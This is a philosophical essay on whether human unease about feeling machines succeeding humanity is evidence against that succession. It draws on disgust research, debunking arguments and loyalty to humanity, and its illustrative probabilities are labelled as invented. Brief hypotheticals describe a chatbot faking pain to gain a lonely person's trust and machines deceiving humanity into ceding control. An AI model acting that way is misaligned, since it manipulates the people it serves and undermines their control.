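Daniel Kelly reached a similar conclusion from the psychology of disgust in a 2011 book. He summarises the theory behind it in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*. According to this theory, disgust combines two evolved mechanisms, one that protected the gut from poison and another that protected the body from infection and parasites. Disgust later came to reinforce social norms and mark the boundaries between groups as well.

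For its original jobs, it makes sense for disgust to err towards false alarms. Suppose some food is poisonous with probability *p*. Refusing safe food costs an animal *c*, and eating poison costs it *L*. The animal does better to refuse whenever

$$pL > (1-p)c, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If eating poison were, hypothetically, 99 times as bad for an animal as missing a meal, the animal should refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being poisonous, so it would turn down a lot of safe food.

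Disgust is weak evidence of danger despite its false alarms, since rotten meat disgusts people more often than fresh meat does. Kelly's stronger point is that disgust kept its old features when it began to serve social purposes. For example, people worry that disgusting things will contaminate whatever they touch. This helps them avoid germs, but it leads to irrational fears of moral taint when they are disgusted by other people. Disgust also makes it easier to dehumanise others, and its triggers vary from culture to culture. Kelly thinks that when only one side in a moral dispute feels disgust, this has no bearing on who is right.

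He sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If a psychological mechanism is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the intuitions it influences, we should discount those intuitions as far as we can.
2. Disgust is problematic in this way, and we can identify the intuitions it influences.
3. We should therefore discount them as far as we can.

Kelly doesn't claim that every feeling with an evolutionary history is suspect, or that a judgement is false because someone was disgusted when making it. A disgusted person can be right for other reasons. He admits that he can't define "problematic" in general and expects philosophers to judge each mechanism separately.

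In *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014), Kelly and Nicolae Morar go further, arguing that disgust is unfit for any moral or social role. But whether a feeling is evidence is a separate question from whether it is useful. In *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, Besong distinguishes two of Kelly's claims, that disgust should carry no weight in judging an action and that nobody should use it to motivate people, and rejects both. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that unease about machine successors is useful because it makes people take the subject seriously.

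### Whether disgust can be right

According to Fischer, defenders of disgust reply that the sceptics' objections are too broad if they count against every emotion, since anger and pity also misfire, vary between cultures and have evolutionary histories that don't match their moral uses. If the objections establish only that disgust can mislead people, disgust might still be right most of the time.

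Anyone who wants to show that disgust is often right has to say what it responds to. In *The Good and the Gross*, Plakias (2013) suggested that moral disgust responds to social contagion. It could protect people from behaviour that spreads by imitation, just as disgust at rotten food protects them from germs. Plakias later described moral disgust as a signal that stops people from copying violations of a norm.

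Fischer doubts this. Habits such as taking office supplies home and repeating gossip spread easily but disgust few people. Many acts that disgust people, such as a brutal murder, are unlikely to spread. The murder would also be just as wrong if nobody imitated it, so the risk of contagion explains little of what is wrong with it.

Kumar (2017), in *Foul Behavior*, argues that disgust is a fitting response to a narrower set of wrongs, namely cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, because they pollute and spread. He cites research in which these wrongs frequently disgust people. The Journal Entries podcast episode *Foul Behavior with Victor Kumar* (2021) explains that they pollute social relationships by eroding the trust that people expect of one another.

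If Kumar is right, disgust would be a fitting response to machines that exploit trust, such as a chatbot that faked pain to win a lonely person's confidence or a civilisation of machines that tricked humanity into giving up control. But the Delta-Cray and Ellix didn't deceive anyone, and readers were uneasy even after learning that the machines' feelings were, or would be, real. Kumar's defence therefore doesn't support an aversion to successors merely because they have feelings.

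Fischer proposes that disgust works as a moral rule of thumb, by which something is wrong if it is disgusting and we wouldn't do it. On this view, disgust can be evidence even if it didn't evolve to detect anything moral. But the rule relies on a settled sense of what "we" wouldn't do. People have such a sense about cannibalism, but they have had no occasion to develop one about handing civilisation over to machines.

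### Whether an argument about disgust applies to eeriness

Gray and Wegner's readers rated their unease, not their disgust, which makes it harder to apply either Kass's argument or Kelly's to the ratings. Kass credits revulsion and horror with wisdom, but a person can be slightly creeped out by a computer without feeling either. Kelly's evidence of false alarms, fears of contamination and dehumanisation all concerns disgust, so it doesn't show that eeriness has the same faults.

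Researchers could test whether eeriness works like disgust by checking whether it also spreads to harmless objects. People may refuse soup that a sterilised cockroach has touched, but they may not refuse a notebook that had been lying next to the Delta-Cray. If they happily used the notebook, eeriness would lack the main feature that makes disgust a poor guide to social life. Nobody seems to have tried this with a machine that supposedly feels.

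The two feelings do overlap, though. If Mori was right that the uncanny feeling protects people from dangers such as corpses, it probably errs towards false alarms for the same reason disgust does. But his guess was about bodies, so it doesn't obviously apply to a faceless computer.

So the conclusions about disgust don't apply to eeriness, but the form of Kelly's argument does, because his first premise is about any psychological mechanism and doesn't mention emotion. Applying the argument requires identifying the causes of eeriness and determining whether they are problematic in a relevant way.

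### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its support because of what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. **Causal premise.** Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. **Epistemic premise.** The process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to whether the belief is true.
3. **Conclusion.** The person's belief is unjustified.

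The clearest example is someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. Kahane also describes a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable. She would admire him just as much if he had done the opposite, so her admiration is no evidence that he behaved well.

The mother suggests a test for the aversion to machine successors. Would its cause make people recoil just as much from a good successor as from a bad one? If it would, the argument is:

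1. People believe that machine successors would be unacceptable because they feel an aversion to machines with humanlike minds.
2. Whatever causes the aversion would cause it whether or not the successors were acceptable.
3. Their belief is therefore unjustified, unless they have another reason for it.

The first premise is a strong claim. Kahane points out that every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't discredit the theory of relativity. An off-track cause debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for causes that respond to the truth. Nobody has measured how much of people's opposition to machine successors comes from eeriness, and some of it surely comes from thinking about what would happen to humans.

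A person can also come to hold a belief for better reasons than whatever first led to it. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he may have later found good reasons for it, and those reasons could have sustained his belief. Similarly, a person who first disliked the idea of machine successors because she found robots creepy might later discover a sound argument against such successors.

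The argument is also limited because it can show that a belief is unjustified but not that it is false. Even if the aversion is worthless as evidence, machine successors may still be unacceptable, and anyone who wants to show that they are acceptable needs a separate argument.

Kahane points out that the debunking argument presupposes facts about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, an assumption debunkers often overlook. On some rival views, people's deepest concerns are the source of value, so there is no independent truth that those concerns could fail to match. A person who holds such a view can ignore the debunking argument if the aversion is among her deepest concerns, but not if it is a passing reaction she would rather not have.

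### Applying the test to each explanation

If a threat to human distinctiveness causes the aversion, the aversion is poor evidence that machine successors would be unacceptable. A civilisation of kind, contented machines would undermine the special status of human feeling at least as much as a civilisation of cruel, miserable ones. It might undermine it more, because people see morality and love as traits that set humans apart from AI. In that case the better successor would be the more threatening one, and a strong aversion would be slight evidence in its favour. This reasoning doesn't apply if losing human distinctiveness is itself a good reason to reject a successor.

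If the aversion comes from category violation, it also isn't evidence that machine successors would be unacceptable, because a machine that feels combines the same two categories whether its life is good or bad and whether it treats humans well or badly. Not knowing how to treat such a machine is a real moral problem, but it would arise equally with good and bad successors.

Expectation mismatch depends on the observer as well as the machine. Someone in 2012 who had never heard a computer talk about its feelings might be shocked by a civilisation of feeling machines, while her granddaughter might find the same civilisation ordinary, even though its worth hadn't changed. If surprise were a guide to acceptability, people could make a bad successor acceptable by getting used to it. We do have less evidence about how an unfamiliar thing will behave, which is a reason to be careful with it and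 find out more before deciding whether it is acceptable.

The aversion is better evidence if it responds to perceived danger. A successor that would kill or oppress people is unacceptable for that reason, so the aversion would at least partly reflect a good reason to reject a successor. But people don't detect danger very precisely. They feel more threatened by robots that can disregard commands, and think an assistant is more harmful if it acts for itself. Even a peaceful civilisation of machines would have this independence if it ran its own affairs.

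| Proposed cause of the aversion | Would it make people recoil from a good successor too? |
|---|---|
| Threat to human distinctiveness | yes, and perhaps more than from a bad one |
| Category violation | yes, equally |
| Expectation mismatch | yes, if both are equally unexpected |
| Perceived danger | less than from a bad one, if people can judge danger |

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the aversion should change someone's mind. As before, *A* is the fact that people feel the aversion and *U* is the claim that a machine succession would be unacceptable. Then

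$$\frac{P(U \mid A)}{P(\text{not } U \mid A)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(A \mid U)}{P(A \mid \text{not } U)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the succession is unacceptable, given the aversion. The right side is the odds before considering the aversion, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the aversion if the succession is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the succession is acceptable.

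The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a person starts with even odds (50%) that the succession would be unacceptable. If people would recoil from an unacceptable successor and an acceptable one with the same probability, say 0.75, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%. If they would recoil from an unacceptable successor with probability 0.8 and an acceptable one with probability 0.4, the ratio is 2 and her odds become two to one, or about 67%.

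Kass gives weight to repugnance because it is widespread. But Kahane quotes Parfit's point that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. The same is true of any other shared cause. If two people judge independently and each reaction has a likelihood ratio of 2, together they raise the probability that the attitude is justified from 50% to 80%. If a shared cause makes them both react the same way, the first reaction raises it to 67% and the second adds nothing. Similarly, if a million people have all seen the same films about killer robots, their aversion may be little better evidence than one person's.

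### When the feeling has several causes

An aversion with an off-track cause may have an on-track cause as well. Suppose there is a 70% chance that people recoil from a successor simply because it is a machine that feels, however good it is. Suppose they also recoil from signs of danger, with probability 0.6 if the successor is unacceptable and 0.1 if it is acceptable. If the two causes work independently, people fail to recoil only when neither has an effect, so

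$$P(A \mid U) = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.88,$$

$$P(A \mid \text{not } U) = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.73.$$

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, which raises the probability of danger from 50% to 55%. If danger were the only cause of the aversion, the ratio would be 6 and the probability would rise to 86%. Danger still triggers the aversion, but the other cause triggers it so often that the aversion is only weak evidence of danger.

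| Invented case | Aversion if unacceptable | Aversion if acceptable | Probability of unacceptable, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause ignores the successor's worth | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Aversion twice as likely if unacceptable | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Danger plus an off-track cause | 0.88 | 0.73 | 55% |
| Better successors more threatening | 0.60 | 0.80 | 43% |

How strongly people feel the aversion might be more informative than whether they feel it. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still shows which days are warmer. If people felt some unease about every machine with feelings but much more about the dangerous ones, the extra unease would be evidence against those machines. The existing experiments can't show whether this happens, because they didn't describe better and worse machines with the same kind of mind.

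People can also examine the evidence of danger directly. Once they know how machine successors would treat humans, learning that dangerous machines frighten people adds nothing. The aversion is useful mainly while they don't know its cause. This supports Midgley's advice to look for the reason behind the aversion more than it supports counting the aversion as separate evidence once the reason is known.

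### Debunking enthusiasm

Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, and here they do. Even if the aversion is discounted, it doesn't follow that people who don't feel it are better judges of machine succession. In both samples that read about Ellix, people who enjoyed technology were less disturbed by its mind, and enjoying technology has no obvious connection with whether a machine civilisation would be good. If that enjoyment is why some people welcome the idea, they are in the same position as the doting mother.

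Midgley offered a less flattering explanation of some of this enthusiasm. The physicist Freeman Dyson had imagined life continuing without flesh and blood, in a sentient computer or a black cloud in space. J. D. Bernal had earlier predicted that our descendants would do without organic bodies. Midgley saw a fear and hatred of the flesh in such visions. She didn't support this with a survey, and Dyson's reasons may have been quite different. But her explanation is no weaker than an equally unproven claim about the motives of people who find robots creepy.

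This kind of debunking can also undermine beliefs that its users want to keep. Kahane gives the example of the argument that people care less about distant strangers only because humans evolved without any contact with them. Utilitarians use it to argue that we should help strangers as much as neighbours. But evolution also explains why people help their neighbours, so the same argument could show that nobody has any reason to help anyone. Similarly, a person who discards the aversion to machines that feel because of its psychological origins may have to discard the belief that happy lives are worth creating, which also has psychological origins. The main argument for machine successors depends on that belief.

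This objection is serious for arguments that rest on evolution alone, but it is weaker against the test of whether people would recoil equally from good and bad successors. A judgement doesn't fail that test just for having a cause. Someone who thinks a civilisation of tortured machines would be terrible changes her mind if she learns that the machines are happy, so her judgement depends on how their lives go. The test can't show whether happiness matters, because she has to assume that it does before she can call one successor better than another.

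### An experiment that could separate the readings

Researchers could run an experiment to replace the invented probabilities with measured ones. In the first half, all participants would read about a civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity. The machines would have the same appearance and the same humanlike feelings and abilities in every version, but the versions would differ in how well the machines' lives went and how they had treated people.

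In the best version, the machines are mostly contented, and they took over gradually from humans who had freely chosen to hand civilisation on. They cared for the last humans and kept their promises. In the worst version, the machines live in constant pain and took power by deceit and violence. Two more versions would combine good lives with bad conduct and bad lives with good conduct, to show whether people respond to how the machines live or how they behave.

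The second half would reverse this. Every civilisation would have equally good lives and conduct, but the machines' minds would vary in how humanlike they were. Some machines would enjoy music and friendship, while others would take just as much pleasure in changes in a magnetic field. All of them would have to feel something, or their lives might not be equally good.

A simple model for the results is

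$$R = b_0 + b_1 G + b_2 H + e,$$

where *R* is a person's aversion, *G* is 1 if the machines' lives and conduct are good and 0 if they are bad, *H* is 1 if their minds are humanlike and 0 if they are alien, and *e* is unexplained variation.

| Reading of the aversion | Effect of better lives and conduct ($b_1$) | Effect of more humanlike minds ($b_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| It responds only to likeness to humans | none | more aversion |
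| It responds only to lives and conduct | less aversion | none |
| It responds to both | less aversion | more aversion |

The first half would also estimate the likelihood ratio. If 70% of people recoiled from the worst civilisation and 35% from the best, the ratio for distinguishing them would be 2. The groups would have to be large, because the debunking argument requires showing that any difference is too small to matter.

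Researchers should ask people separately how eerie, disgusting and frightening they find peaceful and violent machine successors, and then whether each succession would be acceptable. Violent machines will obviously frighten people more, but the study would show whether people also find them eerier. If only fear changed, then fear, but not eeriness, would be some guide to which successors are bad. The researchers should also describe human civilisations with the same lives and conduct, since people may dislike any violent population equally, whether human or machine.

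Some participants won't believe the contented machines are really contented, or will suspect the peaceful ones are hiding something. The researchers would have to ask participants about this, since a person who recoils from a good successor because she believes it is bad isn't making the mistake the debunking argument describes.

Kass could still reject the whole design because, by counting a successor as good if its members live well and behave well, the researchers would be assuming that likeness to humans is morally irrelevant. If there is something wrong with machines taking over feelings that belonged to human beings, an aversion that grows with their likeness to humans would be a response to the very feature that makes them objectionable. The experiment can't settle this disagreement because it can only show what causes the aversion, not what makes a successor unacceptable. Someone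 who takes Kass's side would have to explain why the likeness is objectionable, or maintain that reason can't fully express why.

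## Whether a threatened human identity can itself be a reason

People who dismiss the aversion sometimes say that it only reflects a threatened human identity. "Only" could mean that nothing else, such as perceived danger, causes the aversion. Psychologists can test that claim. It could also mean that a threat to human identity can't give anyone a reason to object. No experiment can establish that, because it is a claim about values.

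Suppose a man refuses to sell his childhood home to a buyer who would knock it down and build a better house. A neighbour who said that he refuses only because he is attached to the place would be right, but would only be stating the man's reason. The man never claimed that his house was better than others, so proving that it isn't would not answer him.

A debunking argument can show that the aversion is poor evidence about how good machine successors would be. Someone who appeals to attachment can accept this and still claim that humans may prefer humanity to continue because it is theirs.

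### Loyalty without superiority

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended such an attachment in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it.
2. Humans do matter to humans, and whether a creature is human makes a large difference to how we treat it.
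3. Critics who say that only traits such as rationality or the capacity to feel should matter are also relying on what humans value.
4. Their view therefore has no firmer foundation than loyalty to humanity, and "it's a human being" can be a reason without further support.

Williams imagined aliens who are smarter and better than us, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, adds that the aliens are disgusting. But Williams's reason for resisting them was loyalty to one's species, which would apply equally if the aliens were beautiful.

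Peter Singer replied that we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find our removal necessary to prevent much greater misery, but he would accept it if it were necessary. Julian Savulescu answered that people could resist out of self-interest, even if morality required them to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

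The third premise is the most disputed. Savulescu argues that pain gives us a reason to relieve it because pain is bad, whether or not we care. If he is right, concern for feeling has a basis that loyalty to a species may lack. Grau replies that if such reasons exist, humans could equally have one to care about humanity.

Who counts as human is also unclear. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks it shows that the everyday sense of "human" was never about chemistry, so the silicon people would still be human. On his reading, being artificial might not by itself exclude a machine from our loyalty. But the silicon people had always lived among us as neighbours and relatives, unlike a new civilisation of machines.

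### Keeping what already exists

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this bias with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*, on Cohen's view he should still have kept *David*, because people who value a statue value that particular statue, not just the amount of beauty in it.

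Cohen also thought that a thing can matter because of its relation to the person who values it, as a wedding dress matters to the woman who wore it. He applied both ideas to humanity. He thought that humans have a certain kind of value, and that we have an additional reason to preserve them, "which is that they are us". He would even have kept some of our faults, such as envy, as part of humanity.

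Cohen gave an example close to a machine succession, in which a man gradually replaces the defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones. Cohen called this "surely a ghastly scenario", though Pugh and colleagues doubt that everyone would agree. A reader who recoils at the example may be feeling the same aversion that is in question, so that reaction can't settle whether the aversion is justified.

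Pugh and colleagues also point out that only particular people exist now, not future ones. If everyone alive lived out a full life and machines gradually took over, no existing person would be destroyed. A defender of Cohen therefore has to treat humanity itself as an existing thing. One way is to appeal to history, which Pugh and colleagues think explains much of the bias. If Michelangelo had finished *Eve* five minutes ago and wanted to reuse the material for something better, there would be less reason to stop him. Humanity has a very long shared history, so on this account it is more like *David* than the newly finished *Eve*.

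### Why people care what happens after they die

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that our existing attachments give us strong reasons to want humanity to continue and flourish. Meijers and Wolters (2020) describe four kinds of these reasons in their review, *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* Scheffler did not present them as objections to machines, so the last column of the table extends his argument.

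| Reason | What it rests on | Could feeling machines satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | many projects, such as medical research, would lose their point if humanity ended | sometimes, if machines continued the project and it wasn't for humans' benefit |
| Love | people would grieve at the end of humanity itself | no, unless they thought of the machines as part of humanity |
| Valuation | people want music, traditions and friendship to survive | partly, if machines also came to value them |
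| Reciprocity | future people depend on us, and the value of our activities depends on them | perhaps, if machines could take the place of future people |

Meijers and Wolters suggest that love is the most basic of the four reasons, since people would hardly devote themselves to projects that outlast them if they didn't already care about humanity. It would also be the hardest for machines to satisfy.

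How hard it would be to lose humanity depends on what people love about it. Wallace, a philosopher who has written about Scheffler's book, argues that they love a species that has sustained cultural and personal meanings, rather than just a biological group. Machines that kept up human music and jokes might then preserve some of what people love. However, Wallace notes that biological limits give many human activities their point. For example, a marathon would mean little to runners who never got tired.

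Danaher is more optimistic, and argues that creating "artificial offspring", robots with a mix of human and nonhuman qualities, could make our lives more meaningful. He draws on Scheffler's idea that people's lives gain meaning from the humanlike lives that continue after they die. So a person could accept much of Scheffler's argument and still welcome machine successors.

Greaves raises a more basic problem in her review, *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?* She thinks Scheffler mostly says that we care about humanity, which leaves open why we should. She also finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to how future people make our lives feel worthwhile when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Similarly, it would be strange to oppose a vast and happy machine civilisation mainly because one's own work would feel more worthwhile if humans carried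 it on.

The attachments could still matter morally in another way. Meijers and Wolters suggest that if people need humanity to have a future in order to live meaningful lives, they may owe it to one another to protect that future. A planned end to humanity could then wrong people alive today even if it shortened nobody's life. Shiller's condition that replacement must require little sacrifice from humans would also be harder to satisfy.

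### A reason to prefer humans

Williams, Cohen and Scheffler give humans reasons to prefer that humanity continue, but none of these reasons shows that machine successors would be bad. A mother may hope her daughter wins a race without thinking it would be worse if another child won. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because whether someone has them depends on who that person is.

One can add this preference to the earlier comparison between a human future worth *H* and a machine future worth *G* if the machines can feel, which has probability *p*. If *k* is the extra weight that a human may give to humanity, she would prefer replacement only when

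$$pG > H + k.$$

A neutral observer would leave out *k*, and a machine loyal to its own kind could add a similar weight on the other side. If we use invented values and set *p* at 25% and *k* at half of *H*, the machine future would have to be more than six times as good as the human one, instead of more than four times. A philosopher who thinks that loyalty can't be measured on the same scale as welfare would reject the formula.

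Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, think the extra weight of loyalty to humanity is small, and does little more than break ties. They imagine a burning building from which you can save only one individual. If the choice is between a permanently unconscious human and a kind alien with a mind like ours, they think you must save the alien. If both have minds like ours, they think it may be permissible to choose the human, because humans share a history.

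On this view, loyalty might justify preferring humans to machines whose lives would be about equally good, but not to machines whose lives would be far better. If Williams is right that being human is a basic reason, *k* could be much larger. None of these arguments bases the size of *k* on the eeriness ratings, and a person can love humanity deeply without finding robots creepy.

### The comparison with hostility between human groups

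According to social identity theory, a threat to a group's distinctiveness can also lead people to belittle or avoid other humans. If male surgeons felt that their profession lost some of its distinction when women joined, their discomfort might be sincere, but it would not justify keeping women out. If such discomfort can't justify excluding other humans, it is hard to see why it could justify rejecting machines.

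Pugh and colleagues make a similar objection. Many people think you may save your drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers. But sharing a race with one stranger does not permit you to save him instead of two others. A defender of loyalty to humanity has to explain why it resembles loyalty to a brother more than loyalty to a race.

Williams argued that racism and the prejudice in favour of humans usually work differently. Racists who try to justify themselves tend to offer false claims, for example about intelligence, while people who favour humans say openly that being human is the reason. Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. According to Grau, Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and admitted that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*,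 says that critics have misunderstood Williams's essay.

Williams compared resistance to the aliens with a human group defending its culture against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. He knew that loyalty to a culture often comes with lies and violence. But people accept some reasons of this kind. The wish to keep a small language alive is a good reason to teach it to children, though not to attack people who speak another. So whether a threatened identity can justify an action depends on what the action is.

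The surgeons and people who dislike machines with feelings may go through much the same psychological process. Both value a trait partly because others lack it, and both resist sharing it. The comparison is fair to that extent, and a person who wanted to mistreat an existing machine because its feelings made humans less special would have no better excuse than the surgeons.

The comparison is weaker when machines would replace humanity. Male surgeons could go on operating alongside women, but a succession might leave no humans at all. People who are hostile to immigrants also often claim that their group is being replaced, so this difference matters only if the replacement is real. The cases also differ if nobody has built the machines yet, because women who want to be surgeons already exist and lose something if men exclude them, while a machine that nobody builds can't lose anything.

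People can also reasonably doubt whether a machine feels. It has never been reasonable to doubt that another human group feels pain, since all humans have similar bodies and react to injury in similar ways. A machine may have neither a similar body nor similar reactions, or it may imitate the reactions without feeling anything. This doubt is a reason to hesitate before handing civilisation over to machines, but it doesn't justify treating them harshly, because they might feel.

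Williams's defence of favouring humans over animals is weaker when applied to machines. He observed that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will, so humans have to decide how to treat them. A machine that felt could presumably state its own case. Today's chatbots already produce sentences about having feelings, but those sentences alone don't show that the chatbots feel anything.

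### Losing uniqueness and losing humanity

A machine with feelings could end human uniqueness while everyone went on living as before. That is different from machines replacing humanity, which could happen whether or not the machines felt anything.

| Event | Are humans still the only beings with humanlike feelings? | Does humanity continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling machines live alongside humans | no | yes |
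| Feeling machines replace humans | no | no |
| Unfeeling machines replace humans | yes, until humans are gone | no |
| An asteroid kills everyone | yes, until humans are gone | no |

People who read about the Delta-Cray were judging something like the first case, because nobody told them that the computer would replace anyone. The attachments that Williams, Cohen and Scheffler describe count against the end of humanity in all the other cases, including the two in which no machine ever shares our feelings. Humanity is gone in each of those cases, though what comes afterwards may make some of them better than others.

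A person who objects to the end of humanity therefore doesn't strengthen her objection by pointing out that people are uneasy about machines that feel. Her objection would be just as good if everyone found the Delta-Cray charming. And if she didn't care whether humanity continued, unease about the Delta-Cray wouldn't give her an objection.

She might reply that the unease is an early warning, since machines that live alongside humans may later replace them. People can assess that danger by looking at what the machines are able and inclined to do. A machine doesn't need feelings to take control, so unease that is mainly about machines' feelings would be a poor guide to the danger.

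Attachment to humanity doesn't require humanity to be unique. Parents don't love their first child less because a second one is born, and *David* would still be worth keeping if another sculptor made a statue just as good. Someone who could value humanity only if nothing else had feelings like ours would be closer to the belief in human superiority that Williams rejected.

Some people may still cherish being unique for its own sake, as the town in the earlier example was proud of having the only university. Cohen's idea of personal value could allow for this, and it might give them a modest reason to prefer that nobody build feeling machines. But Cohen thought justice always outweighs the bias towards existing things, so once such machines existed, people's wish to be special couldn't justify treating the machines unjustly.

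### What the aversion can predict

Even if an aversion justifies nothing, it may help predict what people will do. People who feel threatened by robots also tend to oppose robotics research, so we could expect political conflict if machines that can feel arrived while many people found them threatening. Much of that conflict might be between humans, since people who enjoy technology are less disturbed by a robot's mind.

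Researchers trying to forecast this conflict should ask people about robots in general, not just about robots that feel, because Americans' earlier attitudes to robots predicted their unease better than whether Ellix had a mind. None of the studies behind these predictions tracked whether people later protested, voted or changed what they bought, so they can't show how well unease predicts behaviour.

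How people would treat the machines is harder to predict. Dislike could make people cruel, but they have been gentler with humanlike robots than with machinelike ones. Denying that the machines could feel may be a greater risk than cruelty. Like the people who read about robots in deadly mines, a company or customer who benefited from a machine's work would have a motive to play down what it could feel, even without finding it creepy.

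The aversion also matters for consent. A surgeon has to respect a patient's refusal of an operation even if the reason for it is bad. Likewise, if people would refuse to hand civilisation over to machines, anyone who did so anyway would be acting without their consent, even if they refused only because it threatened their identity. More Americans in Dreksler and colleagues' survey opposed building AI with subjective experience than accepted it, so people currently look unlikely to agree to be succeeded by machines that feel.

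Those answers could change, since people who grow up with machines that seem to feel may consent to things that people today would refuse. But if companies have designed the machines' faces and voices to win people's affection, people may consent because they have stopped feeling uneasy rather than because they understand the machines better.
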